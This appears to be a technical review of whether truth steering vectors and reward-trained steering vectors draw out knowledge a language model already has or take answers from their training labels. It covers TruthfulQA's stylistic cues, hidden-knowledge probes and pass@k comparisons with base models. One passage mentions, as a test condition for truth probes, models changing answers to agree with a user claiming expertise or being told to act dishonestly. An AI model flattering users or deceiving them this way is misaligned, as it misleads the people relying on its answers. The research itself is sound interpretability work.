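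*New improved multiple choice truthfulqa* gives a further reason to think that models were not using such shortcuts. If the extra options had helped models eliminate answers, capable models should do better with more options, yet nearly all of them did better with two. This argument is weaker than it looks. Guessing scores 50% with two options and only about 20% with five, so a model could gain something from the extra options and still score lower overall. More importantly, the argument applies only to unmodified models. A vector fitted to hundreds of labelled answers could learn shortcuts that the model didn't use before.

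The two-option version also has shortcuts. The six-feature classifier in *judging by the cover* picks the true answers with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Most of its advantage over chance comes from negation, since AUROC falls from 0.715 to 0.592 without the two features that measure it. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter language model on half the questions, showing it only the options. It reached 83% on the other half.

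The 68.9% is better evidence of a stylistic cue than the 83%, because it comes from six counts of negations, hedges and word lengths, which contain no knowledge of the facts. The language model's 83% may come partly from such knowledge. Many TruthfulQA answers are complete statements, and a model can recognise, without reading the question, that water cannot be turned into wine.

Other benchmarks leak their labels in different ways. In the question-answering part of HaluEval, made-up answers average 11.2 words and accurate ones 2.3, and the six features separate them almost perfectly (AUROC 0.973). TruthfulQA's true answers tend to be slightly longer than its false ones. A vector that shifted Gemini towards longer answers would therefore raise scores on TruthfulQA and lower them on HaluEval. Kurzeja and Turner's team found this pattern after correcting the swapped labels.

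*Judging by the Cover* also comes closest to directly testing what a fit on TruthfulQA learns. The researchers trained linear classifiers on nine models' frozen representations of the true and false answers. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs about similar misconceptions, with the cues reversed so that the false answer has the negation, hedging and extra length, and the true one is a plain assertion. For comparison, they wrote another 131 pairs about ordinary facts without regard to style.

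The classifier for Llama 3.2 3B scored 63.4% on the ordinary pairs and 26.7% on the reversed ones. Where style and truth disagreed, it usually followed style. Four of the nine classifiers scored above 50% on the reversed pairs, so the problem varies between models.

The researchers also produced a cleaned set of 476 pairs by repeatedly removing the pairs that most reinforce the cues. Retraining on it raised Llama's score on the reversed pairs to 45.0%, compared with an average of 24.2% for 476 randomly chosen pairs. The improvement was statistically significant for five of the nine classifiers. Llama's score was still below chance, so either some stylistic cues remain or its representations contain little that separates these answers by truth.

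These were classifiers, and a classifier's weights can make a poor steering vector. The mass mean shift has less protection against such cues, however. Suppose that truth and style contribute separately to an answer's activations. Then the shift is

μ₊ − μ₋ = t + Σ_f Δ_f u_f,

where t is the contribution of truth, u_f is the direction in which stylistic feature f moves the activations, and Δ_f is how much more of that feature the true answers have on average. A classifier can give a cue little weight if another feature predicts the labels better. Subtracting averages leaves every cue in, in proportion to how unevenly the dataset distributes it. A truth vector computed from TruthfulQA almost certainly contains some negation, though how much of the gain comes from that part is unknown.

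### Narrow and general truth directions

So far, t has stood for a single truth direction. Ying and colleagues found that models have many, some of which work for almost any kind of statement and some for only one. They built FLEED, a collection of true and false statements of five types: fictional, logical, empirical, ethical and definitional. The statements cover topics such as who carried the ring to Mordor and how many sides a triangle has.

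Probes trained on Llama 3.3 70B's activations for one type worked well on the other four. They did little better than guessing (an AUROC of about 0.55) when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, or when the prompt told it to pretend to be dishonest. A probe trained on all the data together worked in every case, so a general direction exists even though training on one type doesn't find it.

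To separate general directions from narrow ones, the researchers trained a probe on all the datasets together, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a set about insider trading. After removing the widely shared directions, they trained probes on each dataset alone. These probes were accurate on the dataset they were trained on and close to chance on the others.

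These narrow directions make it more plausible that LoFiT's vector, which raised scores on TruthfulQA but barely on trivia, strengthened a truth feature specific to misconceptions.

A narrow direction could capture a dataset's style rather than truth, since a stylistic cue found in only one dataset would also work only there. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the FLEED statements, which Ying and colleagues acknowledge may contain subtle biases. However, steering along the narrow directions favoured correct answers on an unrelated factual benchmark, and it is not obvious how a stylistic cue could do that. The effect was small, though, and came mostly from questions the model already got right.

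A fairer test than trivia would still cover misconceptions but change the phrasing. The 131 pairs with reversed cues do this, and anyone can download them, but nobody appears to have used them to test a truth vector fitted on TruthfulQA. If the vector raised accuracy on these pairs, negation, hedging and length could not explain the improvement, whereas a drop in accuracy would probably be due to style.

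## Answers the model never produces in a thousand samples

Rewording the questions takes new data, but another argument about leakage needs only samples from the base model. The argument is that if the base model misses a question in every sample and the steered model gets it right, the answer must have come from the labels.

The argument assumes that any answer encoded in a model will appear in its output if one samples often enough. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Inside-Out* without steering. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, then checked whether the model's activations distinguished the right answer from wrong ones even when no sample contained the right answer.

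### Knowledge as a ranking

The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B each answered about 1,700 questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikidata. The questions ask who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. The researchers picked these four relations because the answers are unambiguous and hard to guess. They left out capital cities, for example, because there are only about 200.

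For every question, the researchers collected one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1. Another language model, Qwen2.5 14B, compared each answer with the one in Wikidata. If Wikidata's wording was missing from the samples, the researchers added it to the candidates.

They then measured how well a score S ranks the candidates for a question q:

K = (pairs with S(q, correct answer) > S(q, wrong answer)) / (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer).

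If K = 1, every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, which the researchers call perfect knowledge of the fact.

Gekhman and colleagues compute three of their scores from the model's output probabilities alone. The first is the probability of writing the answer, and the second is that probability adjusted for length. For the third, P(True), they show the model a candidate answer, ask whether it is correct, and take the probability of "correct". The fourth score comes from a linear probe on the model's activations after it has processed the question and the candidate. They say that a model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a clearly higher average K than any of the output-based scores.

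### Right answers that no sample contained

The probe beat the best output score for all four relations in all three models. Its K was 40% higher on average, 57% higher for Gemma and only 14% higher for Llama. P(True) was always the best output score, and on Llama it did nearly as well as the probe. So a model can sometimes confirm an answer that it is unlikely to write, and researchers can detect this without access to its activations.

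For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. For 64%, none contained Wikidata's exact wording. The difference is the 8% of questions that the model answered correctly but in other words, so only the 56% are relevant to the leakage argument.

On 9% of all questions, the model never produced a correct answer, but when one was added to the candidates, the probe ranked it above every wrong one. The figure falls to 7.2%, or about 120 questions per model, if the model must also give the added answer a probability below 1%. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers' counts imply an average of more than 200 different candidates per marriage question, and a random ranking would rarely put the right one first.

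The assumption behind the leakage argument therefore fails for 9 of the 56 questions that the models always missed. For the other 47, the experiment gives no evidence that the model has perfect knowledge of the answer, though a better probe might find some.

A model's average gap does not reliably indicate how many right answers are missing from its samples. When the researchers used the probe to choose the final answer from the samples, accuracy averaged 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding. Adding the missing right answers to the samples raised the average to 32.0%. The increase was 11.9 points for Mistral and 9.1 for Llama but only 3.9 for Gemma, the model with the largest gap.

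In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some kinds of question that the model usually got wrong. But the probe could choose only from the samples, so the experiment couldn't test answers that never appeared. An answer's absence from 30 samples is also weak evidence that the model never produces it, since by the rule of three the model could still produce it up to 10% of the time.

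### The Volvo B58

Gekhman and colleagues illustrate their method with the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows Gemma's candidate answers.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
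| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model is more likely to write "Volvo" than three of the wrong answers, but it isn't more likely to write "Volvo Buses" than any of them, so K is 3/8. P(True) fails to rank one pair correctly because it gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, and a tie doesn't count as correct. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

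"Perfect knowledge" is a strong term for this result. The probe's scores are probabilities that an answer is correct, and all six are below one half, so at the usual threshold it would classify every candidate as false, including both correct ones. "Volvo" scores only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group".

Gemma did write "Volvo" in some samples, so the example isn't one of the 56% either. Both correct answers also repeat a word from the question, so a probe that just gave higher scores to answers that repeat the question's words would rank these candidates equally well.

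### What the probe could have learned from its labels

The researchers fitted the probe to truth labels, so label leakage could affect it as well as a steering vector. They trained it on 2,000 questions from EntityQuestions' training split and tested it on the test split. They removed questions with several right answers, questions that contain their own answer, and training questions that reappear in the test split. For marriages, they also made sure that nobody asked about in one split was the answer to a question in the other. Otherwise, a training question about one spouse and a test question about the other could concern the same fact.

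They trained the probe only on questions that the model already answered correctly by greedy decoding, and paired each greedy answer with a wrong answer sampled at temperature 2. If they had included questions that the model couldn't answer, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knows the answer to a question, which is useless for ranking different answers to the same question. They didn't test whether this would have happened.

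This choice of training questions also limits leakage, because the labels could hardly supply facts that the model lacked. Answer memorisation is also an unlikely explanation because halving the number of training questions made little difference to the probe's performance.

Distributional leakage is harder to exclude. The filters remove shared questions but not shared answers, so the same record company can be the right answer in both splits. The probe could learn that this company is often the right answer. The probe could also link words in a product's name to the manufacturer, as Zhong and colleagues' naive Bayes classifier did.

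But repeated answers can't explain the whole result. Two people rarely have the same spouse, yet adding the missing answers also increased the number of perfect rankings for marriages in all three models. A preference for famous names wouldn't explain much of it either. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that the correct answers in EntityQuestions are often more obscure than the wrong options.

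The probe could also have learned to prefer tidy names, because every correct training example matches Wikidata's wording, while the wrong ones are sampled at a high temperature, which can produce odd names. In the test, the added answers also have Wikidata's wording, and many of their competitors are improbable samples. A preference for tidy names can't be enough on its own to pick out the right answer, which also has to beat the model's greedy answer, and that is usually just as tidy. A classifier given only the text of the question and the candidates would show how much such cues contribute, but Gekhman and colleagues report no such control.

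### Surface cues and output scores

Nobody appears to have rerun the experiment, but several later studies are relevant. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, did test a text-only classifier, on models that wrote conclusions to logical arguments. The classifier used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and completeness. For a four-billion-parameter model, it predicted correctness better than a probe on the activations (AUROC of 0.947 against 0.818 under strict marking), because the wrong answers were often fragments. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe picked a correct answer for 34 of 39 questions, and a selector using only surface features did so for 35. The answers in *Inside-Out* are short names, which can contain fewer such cues.

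Villuri and colleagues also argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in the model's output scores. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. Its score for "yes" minus its score for "no" still tended to be higher for the valid conclusions (AUROC 0.887), and a probe did only somewhat better (0.964). The model was biased towards "yes", and subtracting one constant from the difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The researchers could choose the constant without labels because they knew that half the conclusions were valid.

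Such a bias can't explain why the probe did better than P(True) in *Inside-Out*. K compares answers to the same question, so a constant preference for "correct" cancels out, and P(True) ranks candidates exactly as the difference between the two scores would. However, P(True) made the model reply with the letter A or B, and Villuri and colleagues found that arbitrary letters can disrupt this kind of score. With one arrangement of letters, their four-billion-parameter model ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards (AUROC 0.03). If Gekhman and colleagues had used words instead of letters, P(True) might have come closer to the probe.

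Other controls suggest that probes do get information about the answer from the model. In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026), probes on Qwen3.5-9B identified the right candidate 97% of the time, or 83% when the vocabulary differed from that of the training set. Choosing by the probability of each candidate's text did no better than chance, and neither did probes fitted to random labels. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares probes on a model's own activations with probes on another model's. When the two models disagree, a model's own activations predict its correctness better than the other model's do, so the probe must be using more than the text and the labels.

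That information may not be about truth in general. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject. Detectors that rely on activations did poorly when the wrong answer was strongly associated with the subject (AUROC of about 0.48 to 0.69 on LLaMA). "B58" seems to be associated with BMW in this way, so the probe's success on that question may not be typical.

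*LUMOS* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that studies of this kind rarely check what the model saw in training. Gekhman and colleagues infer from the probe that a model has stored a fact, without checking whether the fact was in its training data.

### New answers without new facts

The leakage argument would also fail if models could produce answers missing from their samples without being given any facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models that can answer directly or after writing out a chain of reasoning, using the same weights in both modes. Their questions included 1,000 from the same four relations, and they took up to 100 samples per question. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model and dataset, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

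They then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Its single-answer accuracy on EntityQuestions rose from 45.7% without reasoning to 55.4%. The filler contains no facts, so the additional correct answers must have come from the model. Some of the gain could come from switching to reasoning mode, but repeating the sentence worked better than writing it once, so the extra computation also helped.

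*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that frontier models can reach 10–20% of facts only by reasoning. If a model fails to produce an answer in a hundred samples without reasoning but produces it when steered, someone might conclude that the answer came from the labels used to fit the steering vector, though a hundred failures are weaker evidence than a thousand.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tested a case closer to that of a fitted vector. They used reinforcement learning to train all the weights of three models, rewarding each correct answer, and removed test questions about any fact in the training data. With greedy decoding, the trained models correctly answered 6–13% of the test questions that the original model had not answered correctly in any of 128 samples.

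Memorised training answers can't explain these gains. Patterns specific to one dataset probably can't either, because training on one dataset usually improved accuracy on the others. The exception was SimpleQA, a set of very hard questions that the original models rarely answered correctly, where training brought no meaningful improvement.

Yang and colleagues also found that the original models could usually produce the newly recalled facts within 256 samples. So for many of these questions, an answer absent from 128 samples was unlikely but still possible.

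### From recognising an answer to producing it

None of this shows that a steering vector can make the model produce the answers the probe identified. The probe reads activations from an input that already contains the answer, but a vector has to make the model write the answer itself. The model may recognise "Volvo Buses" as correct by retrieving what that company makes, yet fail to retrieve the company from the name of the bus. In that case, its activations before it answers might contain nothing for the vector to strengthen.

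A numerical example shows how far a vector might have to move the output. Suppose the base model gives the right answer a probability of p = 0.0001. The chance that it appears at least once in 1,000 samples is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 9.5%.

More than nine times out of ten, all the samples will miss it. The log-odds of the answer are

ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ −9.2,

measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A vector that raises them by 9.2 nats makes the answer an even bet, so the steered model would write it in about half of its samples. With half that shift, the probability would still be only about 1%.

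The 9.2 nats could come from elicitation, in which the vector strengthens a weak signal the model already has for the right answer.

Correct answers that appear only after steering could also come from leakage. The shift is about 13.3 bits, enough to identify which of 10,000 cities "City 12345" refers to. If the training labels identified the answer, or a regularity that favours it on this question, the vector could supply the whole shift. The probabilities before and after steering would be the same whether the answer came from the labels or was already in the model, so a gain beyond sampling is compatible with both explanations. Telling them apart requires examining what the labels could have contained.

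Either way, the shift has to favour the correct answer over the others. Adding 9.2 nats to the log-probability of every possible answer changes nothing, because the probabilities must still sum to one. Villuri and colleagues could correct a yes-or-no task with a single constant because the same word needed the same adjustment on every question. Here the correct name differs from question to question, so a fixed vector would need the later layers to direct its effect to the right one.

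The required shift also varies a lot between answers. Gemma gave "Volvo" a probability of 1.2%, so the log-odds would have to rise by 4.4 nats for it to have an even chance of writing that answer. The scores in the table imply that "Volvo Buses" had a probability of roughly one in a billion, which would require a rise of about 21 nats. Ying and colleagues' narrow truth directions improved the correct answer's log-probability relative to a wrong one by only 0.05 on average. Trained vectors can probably do more, but producing an answer as unlikely as "Volvo Buses" would take an effect hundreds of times larger than 0.05.

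*Inside-Out* suggests a better test than sampling alone. A researcher could fit a truth vector only on questions that the base model answers correctly, then apply it to questions that involve other relations and that the model missed in all 1,000 samples. If the steered model's new correct answers were mostly ones that the probe had ranked first, elicitation would be the more likely explanation. If new correct answers were just as common where the probe had ranked the correct answer low, regularities in the labelled set would be a more likely explanation. No published study of a truth vector appears to have made this comparison.

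## Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning, compared with the base model's pass@k

Sampling tests work best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Some researchers have trained steering vectors on mathematics problems, and others have compared trained models with their base models over hundreds of samples. The first group trained its vectors using rewards based on whether the final answer was right, not on statements marked true or false, so the results apply to truth vectors only by analogy.

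### How an answer key enters through a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer against a key, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that without the rewards, the attempts contain no useful signal for improving at the task. Training gets information from the key only through the rewards, at most one bit per scored attempt.

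Many attempts provide far less information. Suppose the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and the model guesses uniformly at random. A correct guess reveals all ten bits of the answer but happens only about once in 1,000 attempts, and a wrong guess rules out just one number. The average is about 0.01 bits per attempt.

The training rule has a similar limit. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, weight each attempt y at a problem x by

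a(x, y) = r(x, y) − b(x),

where r is the reward and b(x) is the average reward over all attempts at that problem. If every attempt fails, r and b are both zero, and the problem has no effect on the vector.

A truth label comes with the text of an answer, so DPO can push a vector towards words the model would never have written itself. Reinforcement learning uses a reward that contains no text, so the answer to a problem can enter the vector only if the model writes it during training.

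### One vector per layer

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, added a trainable vector to the residual stream after every layer and froze the model's own weights. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gives 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 trained numbers. They used school-level word problems from GSM8K and harder competition problems from MATH. They rewarded the model for putting the right answer inside a marked box. The table shows percentage accuracy on test problems, averaged over eight samples per problem.

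| Model | GSM8K: base | GSM8K: vectors | GSM8K: all weights | MATH: base | MATH: vectors | MATH: all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 78.9 | 1.5 | 51.4 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 | 28.7 | 65.3 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 0.8 | 22.1 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 32.5 | 50.8 | 52.4 |

The vectors achieve most of the gain from training all the weights, and on one model they exceed it. But the base scores near zero probably reflect format more than arithmetic ability. A model gets no reward if it solves a problem but doesn't box the answer, and the instruction-tuned Llama, which was already trained to follow such instructions, starts at 66.0%. The researchers don't report how much of the gain comes from learning to box answers.

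They conclude that the vectors strengthened reasoning skills the models already had. This conclusion depends on their stated assumption that a steering vector can only amplify features already in the network. But crammed vectors made a model reproduce random words, so the assumption is false for trained vectors in general. Matching the scores of full training doesn't show whether the vectors only strengthened existing skills.

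Their test across datasets is better evidence. For all four models, vectors trained on GSM8K gave at least 87% of the accuracy gain on MATH that vectors trained on MATH itself gave. The answers to GSM8K's school word problems contain nothing about the answers to MATH's competition problems, so the vectors can learn nearly all of what helps on MATH without seeing rewards based on its answers. The remaining explanations for that gain are the format, general habits of working through a problem, and skills that the model already had.

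Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, measured how much of a fully trained model's gain constant shifts can reproduce. They trained one vector per chosen layer to make a frozen model imitate a copy of itself that had gone through reinforcement learning. The vectors recovered over 85% of the gain on most tasks, which included mathematics, science questions and programming. They did much worse at imitating teachers trained in other ways, and some of those runs collapsed. The researchers argue that imitating such teachers requires corrections that vary with the input, which a constant shift can't supply. If so, reinforcement learning makes mostly the same change for every problem, whereas supplying the answers would require a different change for each one.

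The result may extend beyond text. According to *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), steering vectors trained on rewards alone improved an image generator more than reinforcement learning on the model's weights did.

### Opening words and process words

Sinii and colleagues trained a vector in one layer at a time to see how such vectors work. The table shows Qwen2.5-Math 7B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The model sampled its answers at temperature 1 in every row except the second.

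| Version of the model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model, sampled | 14.3 |
| Base model, greedy decoding | 24.8 |
| Vector in the last layer | 29.4 |
| Vector in the penultimate layer | 36.9 |
| Vector in the best single layer | 40.1 |
| Vectors in all layers | 42.9 |
| All weights trained | 43.8 |

The last layer's vector can only make certain tokens more likely, because no later layer processes it. It mainly raises the probability of "To" as the first word of the solution. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the favoured opening is "Step", and the effect is weaker.

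The word "To" contains no answers, so this part of the gain is elicitation. Training on the rewards did add information about the best opening, but this is a fact about the model, not about any problem. Other parts of the gain don't need training. Greedy decoding alone covers over a third of the gap between the sampled base model and the fully trained one, and greedy decoding with "To" in the prompt covers roughly 70%. For Llama, greedy decoding alone covers two thirds.

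The penultimate layer's vector also favours "To". Later in the solution, it makes line breaks, the symbols that open Python comments, and words that describe a process more likely, such as "calculations" where the base model would have written "solution". The researchers suggest this may keep the model from finishing too early. In Qwen, the vector leaves the attention patterns almost unchanged and works mostly through the last multilayer perceptron.

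The middle layers' vectors work best, but nobody has yet explained them in this detail. They could be adding knowledge to the model rather than only changing which words it chooses, although a single vector that helps on six benchmarks is unlikely to contain the answers to any of them.

Sinii's team also moved sets of vectors between related models. On a scale where a model's own vectors score 1 and no vectors score 0, vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 0.94 on the instruction-tuned version. Other transfers scored lower, and vectors from Qwen2.5-Math 7B scored −0.34 on the instruction-tuned 7B model, which is worse than using no vectors. Successful transfer means the two models respond to the vectors in similar ways, but it is weak evidence against leakage because closely related models might also read stored content in similar ways.

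### Thirteen parameters

Morris and colleagues reduced the number of trained parameters much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, is not a steering vector. It changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ,

where U, Σ and V come from a factorisation of W, the matrices P are random and fixed, and only the numbers v₁ to v_u are trainable. Many matrices can share the same numbers. Since the model multiplies W′ by its activations, the effect varies with the input, unlike that of a constant shift.

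Reinforcement learning on GSM8K's 7,500 training problems raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on other problems in the dataset from 76% to 91% by training only 13 numbers. With 120 numbers, accuracy reached 95%. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 208 bits, or less than 0.03 bits per training problem, so they can't contain the answers even to the problems used for training. Choosing among the seven learning rates the researchers tried adds less than three bits.

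The 15-point gain is hard to interpret because the paper also lists a GSM8K score of 88.2% for the untrained model, taken from another team's evaluation. The two measurements of the untrained model differ by 12 points, which suggests that the prompt or the scoring matters a great deal, and that training the 13 numbers may have done little more than adapt the model to them. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Training 13 numbers on MATH raised the average over six benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for training all 7.6 billion parameters.

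Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce written solutions, worked much less well at this size. It reached 83% on GSM8K with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues estimate that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They suggest that the model has to store irrelevant details of the solutions because the data doesn't mark which details matter for solving the problem, whereas rewards separate what helps from what doesn't.

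Truth vectors are closer to the supervised case, since researchers fit them to answers that people wrote. Such a vector can pick up the wording of the labelled answers, including the denials common in TruthfulQA, whereas a vector trained on rewards is trained only on the model's own wording. The small size of TinyLoRA's updates is therefore good evidence that a little information can unlock a lot of performance, but it doesn't show that a truth vector gets equally little information from its labels.

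Morris and colleagues think the model may already know enough and only have to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Consistent with this, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best score, and Qwen needed about a tenth as many as Llama. The researchers mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

### The base model as a ceiling

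If training only makes a model's existing solutions more probable, the base model should find the same solutions when it gets enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. A trained model should solve more problems than its base model even at large k if it has gained new abilities, but should lead at k = 1 and lose that lead as k grows if it has only become more consistent.

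They trained all the weights of Qwen2.5 7B on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection, then tested the model on 821 others and on MATH500, a set of 500 easier problems. The table shows the results, in per cent, at several points in training.

| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | Omni-MATH test: pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH500: pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
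| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On the Omni-MATH test problems, training almost triples pass@1 but lowers pass@256 by five points. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other model families and on programming and image problems. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version at k = 128. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

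The trained model does worse than the base model at large k partly because its output is less varied. When the researchers raised its temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, it did slightly better but still trailed.

They write that base models overtake trained ones on all benchmarks, but their figures include exceptions. They compared six reinforcement learning algorithms on MATH500, and all six trained models had a higher pass@256 than the base model, by between 0.2 and 1.2 points. The largest gap is six problems, on a test where the base model already solves nearly every problem, so it isn't much evidence that training added new abilities.

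The comparison also needs a case where new information certainly entered the model, to show that the method can detect it. Yue and colleagues tested a model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and its pass@k stayed well above the base model's throughout. Comparing pass@k with the base model's can therefore detect imported skills when the training data contains worked solutions.

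### Gains beyond the base model

The strongest replies rely on results for individual problems or for tasks that pretraining hardly covered. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks the problems that a base model failed in all 256 samples. A noticeable share of them became solvable during training, including problems from a benchmark outside the training data. Other problems stopped being solvable, and these losses increasingly cancelled the gains. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even when some problems become newly solvable. Some of the new successes could be luck, since another 256 samples from the base model would also solve a few of the problems it had missed. The trained model has to solve more of those problems than this second batch would.

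*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses occur on problems the base model solves only occasionally. On these problems, training can settle on a wrong approach and suppress the rare correct one.

Other gains depend on the task. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters solved logic puzzles beyond their base models' reach. On AIME, the larger trained model outscored its base model at every k tested. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses controlled experiments to try to reconcile the conflicting results. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's only if pretraining had covered the task lightly and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. On familiar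 tasks, the base model caught up as k grew.

*INFUSER* (2026) reports a lead over the base model up to k = 128 on four mathematics benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with a strict ceiling. But on a general reasoning benchmark, the base model caught up at k = 4. Some other reported leads use too few samples to test the ceiling. *Table-R1* (2025) stops at k = 32 and *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) at k = 16, while in Yue and colleagues' experiments the base model often needed tens or hundreds of samples to catch up.

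*MATH-Beyond* (2025) proposes testing only on problems that the base model fails in every sample, so that any success by the trained model counts as an expansion. A second batch of samples from the base model is then even more important, because the base model rarely solves some of these problems and happened to miss them in the first batch.

### The ceiling as a test for leakage

No paper on steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning appears to report pass@k curves for both the steered model and its base model. Sinii and colleagues report average accuracy over eight samples in their first paper, and Morris and colleagues don't use pass@k either. The closest paper is *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026), which uses steering to help reinforcement learning and reports pass@k only up to k = 8.

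Average accuracy can't replace the pass@k curves. The base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 0.63% on GSM8K. If it had that chance on every problem, it would solve nearly all of them within 1,000 samples. If it always solved the same 0.63% of problems and no others, its pass@1,000 would still be 0.63%. The steered model's 73.8% would be below the base model's pass@1,000 in the first case and far above it in the second.

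Suppose someone drew the pass@k curves and found that the base model solves every problem the steered model solves. On held-out problems, this would support elicitation, since the model could already produce each answer and the vector only made it more likely. It wouldn't rule out leakage, because a model can learn from labels which of its own answers is right. If the base model already gives both a myth and the truth fairly often, a vector that had memorised the truth label could make it give the truth more often.

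In Yue and colleagues' table, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems between steps 150 and 450, but by only 3.2 on the test problems. Most of the later improvement was therefore specific to the problems whose answers the rewards had confirmed, which looks like memorisation. Over the same steps, pass@256 on the training problems fell further below the base model's. This training changed all the weights, so a steering vector might memorise less, but answers can evidently leak into a model while its pass@256 stays below the base model's.

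Exceeding the ceiling doesn't prove leakage either, because small improvements to each step of a long solution compound. Suppose a solution has 30 steps and the base model gets each one right 70% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the solution with probability 0.7³⁰, or about 1 in 44,000, and has a 0.6% chance of doing so at least once in 256 samples. If a vector raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model succeeds in about 21% of single attempts. The vector would make the model more reliable at steps it could already do, without supplying any answer from the labels.

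This explanation suits mathematics better than short factual questions, where the answer is a single name and there are few steps to improve. For the factual questions that models missed in 1,000 samples, another possibility is that the model recognises an answer it can't produce.

The comparison also depends on the sampling settings. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and nucleus sampling, which can prevent the base model from producing some solutions. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* warns that pass@k is sensitive to such choices. A steered model could therefore exceed the base model's pass@k at one setting but not at another.

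### Lucky guesses at large k

The ceiling is also too high when a model can guess the answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would solve about 64% of the problems if it had 1,024 attempts at each. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that this makes pass@k misleading at large k for problems with numerical answers, and that the base model's apparent advantage may reflect the number of attempts more than its reasoning.

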